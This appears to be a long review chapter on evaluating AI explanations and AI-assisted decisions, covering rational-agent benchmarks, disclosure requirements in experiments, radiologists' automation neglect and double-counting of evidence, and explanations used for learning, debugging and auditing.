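In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues apply the same approach to a decision in which the state is a fact about the AI itself. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test comment, they picked one of the two models at random to continue the text. The task was to decide from the comment and its continuation whether the model had been trained on toxic text, with accuracy as the payoff.

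The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that translated a model's internal activity into 8,192 features, only a few of which were active at once. A language model, Qwen3-14B, described each feature in a sentence or two, and the explanations listed the one to five most important features for each text.

Qwen3-14B also made the decisions in this demonstration, with no human participants, so the "behavioral value" measures how well a language model used the explanations.

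| Features shown | Gain in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |
| 2 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| 3 | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.03) |
| 4 | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.04) |
| 5 | 0.04 (0.03 to 0.05) |

For an ideal agent, the value of the explanation rises up to three features, when the explanation alone provides about 96% of the theoretic value. The fourth and fifth features add almost no information, yet the gain in accuracy doubled from 0.02 to 0.04. The extra features must therefore have reduced the behavioral loss, perhaps by making the pattern easier to recognize. Guo and colleagues conclude that the judge still missed much of the available information, and they suggest training as a remedy.

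Some of that shortfall may come from the instructions. The prompt asked whether the model was "toxic/harmful" rather than what it had been trained on, and told the judge to consider the generated text before the features. Only the prompt with features opened by assigning the judge the role of a security analyst. This difference can't explain why the gain grew from one feature to five, because all five versions used the same wording.

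The ceiling is also uncertain because this explanation, unlike a heatmap, may not be redundant. If the autoencoder's features describe activity inside the model under audit, they depend on how that model was trained and could contain information missing from both the comment and its continuation. If they do, the true ceiling is higher than the text-based benchmark.

Scoring each text separately also makes the task harder than a real audit, in which an investigator can examine many outputs from the same model. An investigator who judges single texts correctly 60% of the time would be correct about 98% of the time by taking the majority of their judgments on 101 independent texts. A gain of 0.04 per text could therefore matter more than it seems.

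### Training a model to find what people miss

In a follow-up, *ComplLLM*, the same group (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark to produce advice as well as to evaluate it. They trained a language model to read a text and list the findings that an existing recommendation had missed. During training, the model earned a reward when its findings would raise an ideal agent's payoff above what the recommendation alone allowed.

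They tested these findings in a preregistered experiment with 232 people, who judged whether a chatbot's last reply in a conversation was toxic. The correct answer was the majority vote of a large pool of annotators. According to the paper, participants always saw the conversation and a label from one demographic group of annotators. Each participant judged seven conversations with each kind of help:

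| Additional help | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% (46.0 to 53.9) |
| Findings chosen without regard to the label | 48.0% (44.0 to 51.9) |
| A second AI's prediction | 48.2% (43.8 to 52.3) |
| ComplLLM's findings | 60.9% (56.7 to 65.1) |

The second AI's prediction contained the most information about the correct answer but didn't help. Guo and colleagues suggest that people may be able to use complementary information only if it is in a form they can interpret.

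The benchmark shows how much of the 11-point gain could have come from new information. In the test data, the label alone agrees with the majority 84.7% of the time. An ideal agent who also has ComplLLM's findings agrees 87.8% of the time, 3.1 points more. If the conversations in the experiment were typical of those data, at least 8 of the 11 points came from a smaller behavioral loss. An ideal agent who reads the conversation would already know everything in the findings, so measured against that agent, the whole gain came from better use of the display.

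But participants scored about 50%, which is odd because they could see a label that is usually right 85% of the time. Even with ComplLLM's help, they would have done far better by copying the label. Either the experiment included an unusually large share of conversations that the label got wrong, or participants mostly ignored the label. That many wrong labels would also change the benchmark, so the researchers would need to recompute it for the conversations that participants saw.

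The experiment also varied how the information was presented. ComplLLM's findings came with a short quotation from the conversation and a sentence of explanation, while the second AI gave only a verdict of toxic or not toxic. People may have benefited from the quotation whether or not the finding complemented the label. To separate these effects, a researcher could present both kinds of findings with a quotation and a sentence of explanation.

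## When a shortfall counts as a human error

Participants in the toxicity experiment would have done much better by copying the label, but this doesn't prove they reasoned badly. Someone who doesn't know how often a label is right has no particular reason to copy it. Every behavioral loss raises the same problem, because the ideal agent knows the information model and participants may not. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline argue that researchers can blame a loss on bias only if they gave participants enough information for a rational agent to identify the best decision.

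### What the researcher has to disclose

A decision is flawed if a better alternative existed. Under uncertainty, the better alternative is the one with the higher expected score, not the one that turns out well. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has decided correctly even if the day stays dry.

To find the decision with the highest expected score, a person needs to know the possible states and actions, the payoff, the prior, and how the signals relate to the states. If the researcher leaves one of these out, participants have to guess it, and their guesses will differ. Hullman, Kale and Hartline call the result "heterogeneity by design." Two people who reason perfectly can then give different answers, and a researcher who accepts only one answer will count the other person as biased. A low score is therefore evidence of bias only if the researcher supplied the facts that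 participants would otherwise have to guess.

Shmaya and Yariv (2016) prove a more general version of this point in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*. If subjects may believe anything about how an experiment works, any behavior is consistent with standard updating, even behavior that looks like overconfidence.

The researcher can convey the prior and the meaning of the signals in several ways. A display that shows the probability of each state needs no separate prior. If there are too many possible signals to describe, as with X-rays, participants can study a set of labeled cases first. The fair standard is then an agent who has learned from the same cases. That agent may score well below one who knows the true probabilities. Even with full disclosure, a loss might still come from participants who skimmed the instructions.

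### Two reasonable responses to one warning

Hullman, Kale and Hartline describe an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book a flight after an AI predicts whether it will be delayed. Participants lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one, so they should turn a flight down only if a delay is more likely than not. Suppose the researcher tells them that the AI correctly labels 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, but not how common delays are. The AI then warns of a delay:

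| Participant's guess at the share of delayed flights | Chance of delay after a warning | Best response to the warning | Correct decisions if 10% of flights are delayed | Correct decisions if 50% are delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | Book anyway | 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | Turn it down | 80% | 80% |

Both participants have applied Bayes' rule correctly. If 10% of flights are delayed, the researcher will conclude that the second participant relies on the AI too much. If half are delayed, the first will seem to rely on it too little. The best response changes when the share of delayed flights passes 20%, and participants have no way of knowing whether the share in the study is above or below 20%.

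Giving only the AI's overall accuracy leaves even more unspecified. An earlier version of the paper, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), notes that a single accuracy figure can result from opposite patterns of error. Suppose the AI is right about 80 of 100 flights and warns of a delay on 40 of them. A participant who overrules ten warnings has overruled too few if all 20 errors are false alarms, but ten too many if all 20 are missed delays, because then every warning is correct.

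The 2025 paper seems to make a mistake in its flight example. Participants also see the probability that the AI is correct given the flight's features, and the paper objects that this probability doesn't take the prediction itself into account. But for most classifiers the features determine the prediction, so taking it into account wouldn't change the probability, which is already the posterior. The paper is right to object that participants can't tell what the figure means, because the display calls it only "the model's confidence in its prediction."

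### How often studies meet the requirement

Hullman, Kale and Hartline randomly sampled 46 papers from a survey of experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Seven dealt only with matters such as perceived fairness or musical taste, which have no right answer. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as relying too much on the AI. The coders checked whether each task had a right answer that participants couldn't be sure of, whether participants knew enough about the signals and states, and whether the payoff was unambiguous.

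| Did participants have enough information to find the best decision? | Papers |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Only in some conditions | 3 |
| Paper too vague to tell | 4 |
| No | 25 |

The paper's main figure, 10 of 39 or 26%, combines the first two rows. The earlier version reported 6 of 35, or 17%, but counted only papers that met the requirement in every condition. By that measure, the share is now 18%. The 2025 paper also states that "at best" over 70% of the studies fell short. That holds if the three papers that met the requirement only in some conditions count as falling short (28 of 39, or 72%). The 25 outright failures alone are 64%.

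The paper doesn't report how often each element was missing, but the published coding shows that in ten of the 25 papers that failed, participants received a flat fee. The coders treated a flat fee as an unambiguous payoff, so these ten papers must have failed for another reason, most likely missing information about the prior or the signals. Hullman and colleagues also say in the earlier version that researchers rarely state the prior.

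Payoffs were also a common problem. Fourteen of the 39 papers paid a flat fee, and 25 judged answers by a different rule from the one they gave participants. Treating a flat fee as a clear payoff is generous, because someone who earns the same for every answer has no best answer. According to the published coding, only three papers gave participants enough information in every condition, paid for performance and judged answers by the rule that determined pay, and two of those three are by the same team.

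These counts depend on judgment. Two of the paper's authors divided the sample between them and discussed only the difficult cases, so most of the sampled papers had a single coder, who also advocated the requirement.

Newer reviews suggest that practice has not changed much. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) examined 97 papers from November 2023 or earlier, some of them from the same survey. Of the 88 that describe their payments, Kaur and colleagues count 41 with a base payment and no bonus, although their other totals imply 36.

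*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies, most from 2023 to 2025. Ten define over-reliance as accepting advice that turned out to be wrong. The others use finer categories, some of which consider the person's first answer, but these also depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of base-rate neglect, likewise counts people as over-relying when they abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Participants could not meet such a standard however much they were told, because they would have to know the outcome in advance.

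### A ceiling and a standard of blame

Researchers can still use the rational benchmark as a ceiling without disclosing anything to participants, because the ceiling depends on the cases, the display and the payoff, not on what participants know. The information gain of an explanation also doesn't depend on whether participants know the prior. Measuring behavioral value doesn't require disclosure either. Hullman, Kale and Hartline accept that a randomized experiment can show that an AI raised people's accuracy, even if participants had neither a prior nor a scoring rule. But the researcher can't then conclude that people without the AI decided badly.

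To judge participants, the researcher needs a second score, *R*ₜ, which is what a rational agent would earn knowing only what participants knew. The behavioral loss then splits into two parts:

*R* − *B* = (*R* − *R*ₜ) + (*R*ₜ − *B*)

The first bracket is the loss caused by the missing information, and only the second can be participants' error. If 10% of flights are delayed, the participant who guessed 50% loses 10 percentage points, all in the first bracket. Without a stated prior, *R*ₜ has no single value, because a reasonable participant might score either 80% or 90%.

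In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw only the classifier's label scored 25 points below the classifier, but nobody had told them how accurate it was, so they had no clear reason to copy it. The shortfall was only about half as large in the group that learned its accuracy, though some of the improvement may have come from just seeing a number.

The informed group's remaining loss of 12 points looks more like human error, but these participants may not have known that people without help are right only 51% of the time. Someone who expected to spot nine fakes in ten had a good reason to overrule a classifier with 87% accuracy. The researcher would also have to tell participants how well people do on their own before blaming that person for ignoring the label.

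### Would disclosure make experiments less realistic?

Travelers and doctors rarely receive a prior and a payoff table, so some researchers leave these out of experiments to let participants use their intuition, as they would in real life. In a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman replies that this doesn't reproduce real life, where people have their own goals and relevant experience. A traveler may need to arrive in time for a wedding, while a crowdworker has to invent a reason to care about the flight. Nothing suggests that crowdworkers with a mix of invented goals decide the way travelers do.

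The objection is stronger for experts, who do bring real knowledge to a study. But an expert's prior may not fit the researcher's cases. A radiologist who rarely sees a certain disease will be misled if half the X-rays in the study show it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that a study that relies on such knowledge tests how well participants' beliefs happen to match the researcher's data. They also see an ethical problem, because people whose bonus depends on their answers can lose money for a reasonable guess. They recommend collecting participants' own predictions first and including them in the information model, as in the reliance framework.

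In some settings, even the ceiling is hard to define. A reader of Hullman's post who had studied hospital patients at risk of sudden decline pointed out that staff might do anything from hanging a bag of fluids to calling an emergency team. And when treatment succeeds, the researcher often can't tell whether the patient would have been in danger without it.

Feedback is a more natural way to supply the missing facts, and Shmaya and Yariv's abstract suggests that information generated during the experiment can make standard updating testable. Hullman, Kale and Hartline accept feedback but warn that people learn little from a single trial. In the flight example, 20 flights are enough to distinguish a 10% delay rate from a 50% one, since participants would see about two delays or about ten. Distinguishing 15% from 25%, on either side of the 20% threshold, would take about 170 flights for a 5%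 chance of error, and the typical study has only about 30 cases. However, a wrong guess between those two rates would lose only five percentage points.

Even a perfect learner makes mistakes early on, so the fair standard is an agent who learns from the same feedback. Feedback can also contradict the instructions. In some of the sampled studies, researchers told participants the AI's accuracy on one set of cases, then gave them another set on which its accuracy was different.

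Disclosure can also defeat the purpose of a study. Hullman, Kale and Hartline imagine an experiment in which participants view election forecasts, decide whether to vote, and earn 25 cents if their candidate wins a simulated election. Voting is free and doesn't affect the simulation, so neither choice is better. Charging for each vote would make abstaining the right answer, and participants who understood the rules would never vote. The experiment would then measure confusion about the rules instead of political engagement. The paper concludes that disclosure is necessary for judging decisions but isn't enough to make a decision worth studying.

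Other researchers object that scoring rules confuse participants, or that people behave the same with or without them. Jessica Hullman (2023) replies in *In the real world people have goals and beliefs* that even if behavior is the same, researchers can interpret it differently. If participants know the goal, researchers can treat their answers as attempts to reach it.

A psychologist who studies probability judgments disagreed in the comments on that post, arguing that it is sensible to ask people to rank job applicants' CVs even though no correct ranking exists. Hullman answered that recruiters at work have a goal, such as hiring the best person, and that rankings they make in a laboratory without a goal cannot be interpreted.

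The psychologist's other example, which is harder to answer, comes from an earlier study. Participants estimated the chances that Greece would leave the European Union, that the United Kingdom would, that both would, and that at least one would. Whatever a person believes, the first two chances must add up to the same total as the last two. Someone whose answers break this rule has made an error, even if the researcher disclosed no prior and no payoff. The disclosure requirement therefore applies to claims that people missed the best decision, not to every charge of irrationality. But a consistency test can't replace the benchmark, because people can give consistent probabilities that have little to do with the signals they were shown.

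## Belief-updating errors behind the behavioral loss

Belief loss and optimization loss measure how many points people lose, but not which reasoning mistakes cause the loss. To find those mistakes, researchers ask for a person's probability estimate before and after they see an AI's advice, then compare the change with the one Bayes' rule prescribes. Such experiments suggest that people give the AI's advice too little weight and treat it as new evidence even when it rests on evidence they have already used.

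### Measuring the weight people give to advice

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. To update on a signal, a person multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the signal appears with the disease as without it. In the made-up biopsy example, the AI flags 80% of ill patients and about 23% of healthy ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. The prior of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 3.5 gives odds of 1.5, which correspond to the posterior of 0.60.

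Logarithms turn this multiplication into an addition, which a researcher can fit as a linear regression:

log odds of the report with AI = *b* × log likelihood ratio of the AI's signal + *d* × log odds of the person's own assessment + error

The economist David Grether introduced this form in 1980. For a Bayesian, *b* and *d* both equal 1. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) call it automation neglect when *b* is smaller than *d*, meaning the person underweights the AI relative to their own judgment, and automation bias when *b* is larger than *d*.

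They estimate a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88 for radiologists. A physician with those weights who starts at 0.30 and sees a flag would move to 0.40 instead of 0.60. If the payoff for skipping a biopsy is 0.5, this physician would still skip every biopsy, and the flag's whole value of 0.04 would become behavioral loss.

Underweighting the AI wastes information but can't by itself make its advice harmful. If *d* is 1 and *b* is below 1, the person's belief moves in the right direction but stops too soon, so any decision they change is one a Bayesian would also change. Someone who overweights the AI can overshoot and switch from a right decision to a wrong one.

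### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a physician thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, then reads a blood test and raises the estimate to 80%. An AI that has read the same test, and nothing else, also reports 80%. The right answer is still 80%, because the AI has only repeated what the test showed. If the physician treats the AI's report as independent evidence, odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, or about 94%.

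The AI's report is redundant here, so any change in the physician's score is a change in behavioral loss. The expected quadratic score falls from 0.84 to 0.82. If a risky treatment makes sense only above a 90% probability, the physician will now give it to patients who should not have it.

This error is called correlation neglect. The 94% is wrong only because the evidence is shared. It would be correct if the AI had read a separate, equally informative test. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A single flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the same patient, the chance is 83% when they used separate evidence, but still 6.5% when the AI merely repeats the physician's reading.

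Double-counting can push a belief in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has studied an X-ray puts the chance at 50%. An AI that reads the same X-ray more accurately says 40%. The radiologist should come down toward 40%. But 40% is above the 15% base rate, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence for the condition goes up to 79%.

Underweighting partly offsets double-counting. With weights of 0.26 and 0.88, the physician with the blood test would report 83%, close to the correct 80%. If a trainer persuaded this physician to give both numbers full weight, without mentioning that they come from the same test, the physician would report 94%.

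### An experiment with professional radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues looked for both errors among 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. For each condition, the radiologists estimated its probability and, unless they ruled it out, said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad conditions, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and its surroundings. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays and did not use clinical history.

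The regression requires two judgments of the same case by the same person, who may remember the first one. The researchers therefore used three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once. In the second, 33 radiologists judged 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists judged 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The regression uses data from only the second and third designs.

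Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored answers against the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet its predictions didn't improve their average performance. With only the X-ray, participants' reported probabilities differed from the standard by an average of 0.226. Adding the AI's predictions raised this difference by 0.003 (interval roughly −0.005 to 0.011), while adding the clinical history lowered it by 0.009.

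The radiologists responded to the AI, moving their probabilities about 18% closer to its predictions. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain, and these gains and losses cancel out in the average.

To test for double-counting, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the regression with three versions of the likelihood ratio. One treats the AI's prediction as unrelated to what the radiologist had already seen. The other two subtract whatever the radiologist's unaided report already predicts.

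| Likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction | Weight on the AI (*b*) | Weight on own assessment (*d*) | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores shared evidence | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allows for shared evidence on the same condition | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allows for shared evidence on all conditions | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The first version fits far better, so the radiologists' reports resemble those of people who treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence. The radiologists underweight the AI in all three versions, but by different amounts. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison.

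If radiologists double-count, the AI should make their assessments worse in predictable cases. In 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI's prediction as independent would push the radiologist's belief the wrong way, and there the AI increased the distance from the standard by 0.042. In another 25.1%, it would push the belief the right way without overshooting, and the AI reduced the distance by 0.095. In the rest, where overshooting was possible, the distance rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, the net change is an increase of about 0.002.

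The researchers' estimates imply that a Bayesian with the same information would reduce the distance by about 0.077, roughly a third of its original value. Some of that reduction probably comes from recalibrating the radiologists' own reports, so it overstates the value of the AI's information. Even so, the gap between the possible and actual gains is large.

The distance measure isn't a proper scoring rule, so it rewards exaggeration. A radiologist who raises an overconfident 5% to a more realistic 20% after an uncertain prediction would seem to get worse. This flaw can't explain the whole result, because uncertain predictions also led to more wrong yes-or-no recommendations, and the estimated Bayesian improved on the same measure.

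The experts' average judgment may also differ from the truth. When Agarwal and colleagues instead scored answers against the average of the other participants who had the clinical history, the AI outperformed only 43% of radiologists, not 78%. The AI still didn't improve radiologists' performance on average under most of the standards they tried, but it is less certain that the AI was better than the radiologists it advised.

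Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists combined the evidence badly or had mistaken beliefs about the AI. The radiologists had learned how accurate the AI was and had seen its output for 50 example patients. A Bayesian would also need to know how often the AI's errors coincide with their own, and this is little information for judging that. Under the disclosure requirement, then, part of the neglect measured by the regression may be ignorance.

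### How overlap decides whether advice helps

Amin and colleagues model a person who double-counts and ask when advice is still worth having. Their central result splits its effect in two:

benefit of advice = marginal information − behavioral penalty

The benefit is the fall in expected loss compared with a person who makes the best use of their own knowledge. The marginal information is another name for the AI's human-complementary value. The penalty is the average distance between the person's answer and the ideal agent's, which for squared error is the mean squared difference. The person in this model has no behavioral loss before the advice, so the penalty is the entire behavioral loss with advice rather than a change in loss.

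Whether the penalty outweighs the information depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In the model, the person and the AI each estimate a quantity by averaging clues of equal quality. Suppose the person has nine clues, the AI has five, and the prior is worth one more. The person knows how good each average is but assumes that no clue is in both. The formulas then give these results, as percentages of the person's squared error without advice:

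| AI's clues that the person already has | Marginal information | Behavioral penalty | Benefit of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 |
| 2 of 5 | 16.5 | 0.9 | 15.6 |
| 3 of 5 | 9.1 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| 4 of 5 | 3.0 | 5.2 | −2.2 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 11.1 | −11.1 |

When the AI and the person share more clues, the person has less to learn from the AI's estimate and more to double-count. With four shared clues, the estimate still contains information the person lacks, but the person would do better not to see it.

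It follows from these assumptions that advice helps as long as

overlap < ½ × (1 + AI's clues / (person's clues + prior))

In the example, the limit is 75%. If less than half of the AI's evidence is shared, even a very weak AI helps. At higher overlaps, the AI has to be good enough to make up for the double-counting. If 60% of its clues are shared, an AI with fewer than two clues does harm, and one with more than two helps. From about 12.5 clues, the AI alone does better than the person with its advice, even though the person still has one or two clues that it lacks. Above 95% overlap in this example, either the person alone or the AI alone always does better than the person with the AI's advice.

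Agarwal and colleagues similarly calculate from their data that, given how radiologists use AI predictions, a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI or to an unaided radiologist, rather than to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

Amin and colleagues expect the overlap in a given field to stay roughly constant as AI improves, because a better system gets more clues from the same sources. The overlap could change if the AI gained a new source, such as a sensor, or if people began to look at different things. They also assume that a person who double-counts gives the AI full weight, but the radiologists gave it less. Underweighting the AI would reduce the penalty for double-counting where overlap is high, but would waste information where overlap is low.

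### Advice of unknown reliability

The radiologists saw exact probabilities from an AI and had been told how accurate it was. Many AI systems give only a verdict, with no information about its reliability. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (short for "data-generating process"), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to such verdicts. They showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each photograph was over 21. An AI then labeled the face either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21," and participants could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the AI's label.

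The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants were right 62% of the time before seeing its advice and 66% after, so they would have gained far more by copying it. They left their answer unchanged in 79% of cases. The regression gives a weight of 0.51 on the AI and 0.78 on the participant's own belief, which is again automation neglect.

But these weights average over opposite errors. The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule with the AI's true error rates, on the assumption that its verdict is independent of the participant's impression:

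| AI's verdict | Belief in "over 21" before | Average belief after | Belief by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 21 | 2.5% | 32% | 7% |
| Over 21 | about 45% | about 53% | 69% |
| Under 21 | about 55% | about 47% | 23% |
| Under 21 | 98% | 78% | 91% |

Participants changed their beliefs too little when they were unsure and too much when the AI contradicted a firm belief. No single weight can reproduce this pattern, because under the regression a belief near 0 or 100% hardly changes.

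A simpler rule fits the averages better. A person keeps their belief if the verdict agrees with it, and otherwise moves it 56% of the way to 50%. From a starting belief of 2.5%, for example, the rule gives 29%. Kovach and colleagues find that it captures 91% of the predictable variation in people's answers, compared with 42% for the regression. But the regression was still the best of three models for 38% of participants.

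The large moves may be more sensible than they look in the table. Participants who were right only 62% of the time often reported probabilities close to 0 or 100%, so many of those reports were probably overconfident. If someone gives faces a 2.5% chance of being over 21 and those faces often turn out to be over 21, that person has good reason to defer when the AI disagrees. Calibrating the first reports before applying Bayes' rule would show how much of the apparent overreaction remains.

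Kovach and colleagues also tested whether participants made these errors because they didn't know how reliable the AI was. They told about half the participants its overall accuracy and, with every verdict, how often it is right about people over 21 and people under 21. Both groups revised their beliefs in nearly the same way. One reason may be that the two groups already estimated the AI's accuracy at similar levels, 68% and 67% on average. Neither group learned how reliable the AI was on faces that looked to them like the one on the screen, which would have told them whether its verdict added anything to their own impression.

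### Learning how good the AI is

People may also underweight advice because they are slow to learn that it is good. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people do three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, in an order that varied between participants. In every round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance the AI would be right next time.

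These estimates concern the AI's reliability rather than the case at hand, so they need a different benchmark. Before each task, participants said how a right or a wrong answer would change their estimate. Biswas and colleagues converted the replies into a number of imagined past observations. Someone who rates the AI at 60%, as firmly as if they had seen ten earlier answers, should lower that estimate by about 5.5 percentage points after one mistake (0.6 / 11 ≈ 0.055).

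Participants updated their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as this benchmark would require. The benchmark starts from their own stated expectations, so the shortfall can't simply reflect facts that the researchers withheld. But their answers to the hypothetical questions are probably noisy, and that noise in the benchmark would make even a perfect Bayesian appear to respond too weakly.

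Participants' opinions of the AI also carried over between tasks. For every 10 points higher a participant rated the AI at the end of one task, their starting estimate on the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response. That is too strict, because participants didn't know that accuracy on one task was unrelated to accuracy on another, and a system's record on grammar is reasonable evidence about its general quality. The carryover could still hurt performance. Someone who leaves the grammar task with a low opinion of the AI may answer picture questions without its help, even though it would have got nine in ten of them right.

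Participants' willingness to let the AI answer depended mainly on how accurate they thought it was. Someone who was slow to learn the AI's accuracy would therefore have reliance loss, even if they combined evidence perfectly.

### What explanations could change

Agarwal, Kovach, Biswas and their colleagues did not test explanations of individual predictions, so any link between explanations and these errors is an inference from their results.

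An explanation could reduce double-counting by showing what the AI's prediction is based on. If a heatmap marks the same shadow that led a radiologist to suspect disease, the radiologist can see that the prediction adds little. If it marks a spot the radiologist had overlooked, the radiologist should give the prediction more weight. In both cases, the benefit would count as a smaller behavioral loss rather than an information gain.

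The same heatmap could also make double-counting worse. In the blood-test example, the AI might add that its 80% is based on a high test reading. A physician who takes this as a third independent reason would go from 94% to 98%, even though the number is still based on only one test.

Third, explanations may make people trust the AI more in general. This would fit Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations led people to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. In the regression, *b* would rise while people continued to ignore shared evidence. Giving both numbers full weight raises the physician's report from 83% to 94%, which is correct only if the AI used a separate test, not the same one. Persuasive explanations could therefore help where people and AI use different evidence but do harm where they use the same evidence.

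General statements about the AI seem not to be enough. The radiologists knew that it used only the X-ray, but they still treated its predictions as independent of their own reading. In the face experiment, learning that the AI used only the photograph had little effect on how the better-informed group revised their beliefs. Explaining each prediction might work better because it shows which evidence the person and the AI share in that case. Kovach and colleagues suggest that people may need to know which features led to a recommendation, or how it depends on information they already have, but did not test this.

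To test this directly, a researcher could record each participant's probability before any advice, then show some participants the prediction alone and others the prediction with an explanation, and fit the regression to each group. If the explanation only raised *b*, it would have worked by persuasion. If the likelihood ratio that allows for shared evidence fit better in the group that saw explanations, the explanation would have helped people avoid counting the same evidence twice. The researcher could also choose which test results the person and the AI each receive, and would then know the exact overlap and the right answer in every case.

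## Purposes that a single-decision benchmark does not credit

A rational-agent benchmark scores one choice per case, under one payoff fixed in advance, against a right answer that the researcher knows. Explanations can have effects beyond that choice. A trainee may remember what a heatmap highlighted and use it on later cases, or a rejected loan applicant may use the bank's reasons to appeal. Neither effect changes the score for the assisted decision, so an explanation can have a behavioral value of zero or less and still be worth showing.

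### Learning that pays off later

Suppose trainee radiologists read 100 X-rays with an AI's help and later read 200 without it. The AI's explanations distract them from its advice, so their accuracy on the assisted cases falls by one percentage point. But they learn from the explanations what to look for, and their accuracy on the later cases rises by two points. They lose one correct decision and gain four, a net gain of three. A researcher who scores only the assisted cases would report a behavioral value of −1 point and conclude that the explanations did harm.

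Scoring all 300 cases corrects the mistake and gives a behavioral value of +1 point per case. With these figures, the explanations break even once each trainee has read 50 X-rays alone. If the hospital never switches the AI off, the trainees may never read that many alone, and the loss on assisted cases continues.

If the explanations are redundant, teaching can improve decisions on later cases only by reducing behavioral loss, so *R*(*X*) still limits the gain.

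The typical published experiment, with one short session and no feedback, leaves little room for such an effect. Detecting a small effect also takes many participants. If people's underlying accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a researcher would need about 430 people per group, each judging 200 later cases, for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain. Testing participants before the training as well would reduce that number. The study should also include a group that sees the right answers instead of explanations, because plain feedback might teach just as much.

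### Restating a purpose as another decision problem

Adding the later cases keeps the method and changes only the decisions it scores. Defenders of the benchmark make the same reply about other purposes. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues argue that their framework fits any use of explanations with a definable true state that is uncertain at the time of the decision. They give these examples:

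| Purpose | State | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | The true labels of new cases | A corrected model | The corrected model's accuracy on those cases |
| Auditing | A model trained on data with a particular bias | Naming the bias | 1 if the name is right, 0 otherwise |
| Recourse (getting a different outcome) | The gap between the prediction an applicant wants and the one they get | A changed application | Minus the square of the gap |

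The debugging version works well for measuring behavioral value. Suppose an X-ray model relies on a scanner mark and is right 70% of the time at a new hospital. If developers who see heatmaps raise its accuracy to 80% and developers without them raise it to 74%, the heatmaps' behavioral value is 6 percentage points.

The ceiling is less useful here. An ideal agent already knows how the labels depend on the X-rays, which is what the developers are training a model to learn, so it would ignore the faulty model and write down the best possible one. If that model is right 92% of the time, the benchmark is 92% regardless of what was wrong with the original. The developers' remaining loss of 12 points then reflects both the faults they missed and a shortage of training data.

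The auditing version is closer to finding a fault, and the toxic-training audit was a simple case of it. In such an experiment, the researcher knows the answer because they planted the bias, whereas in a real audit nobody knows it. An auditor can test a suspected bias by retraining the model without the suspect data and seeing whether the unwanted behavior disappears, but this doesn't reveal unsuspected faults. The payoff is also the same for finding a trivial bias as for finding a dangerous one, and finding a real fault that nobody planted receives no credit.

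A researcher can often restate a purpose in more than one way. Guo and colleagues consider visual explanations that help a developer see which concepts a model has learned. The payoff could reward the developer for identifying those concepts or for improving the model afterward. Guo and colleagues accept both payoffs but find the second more convincing, because improving the model shows that the understanding was useful.

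### Changing or contesting a decision

The recourse example doesn't fit the definition of a decision problem if the state is the gap between the prediction the applicant wants and the one they get. Changing the application changes that gap, whereas a biopsy doesn't change whether the patient has the disease. It is simpler to treat the lender's model as the state, since the applicant doesn't know how it works and can't affect it.

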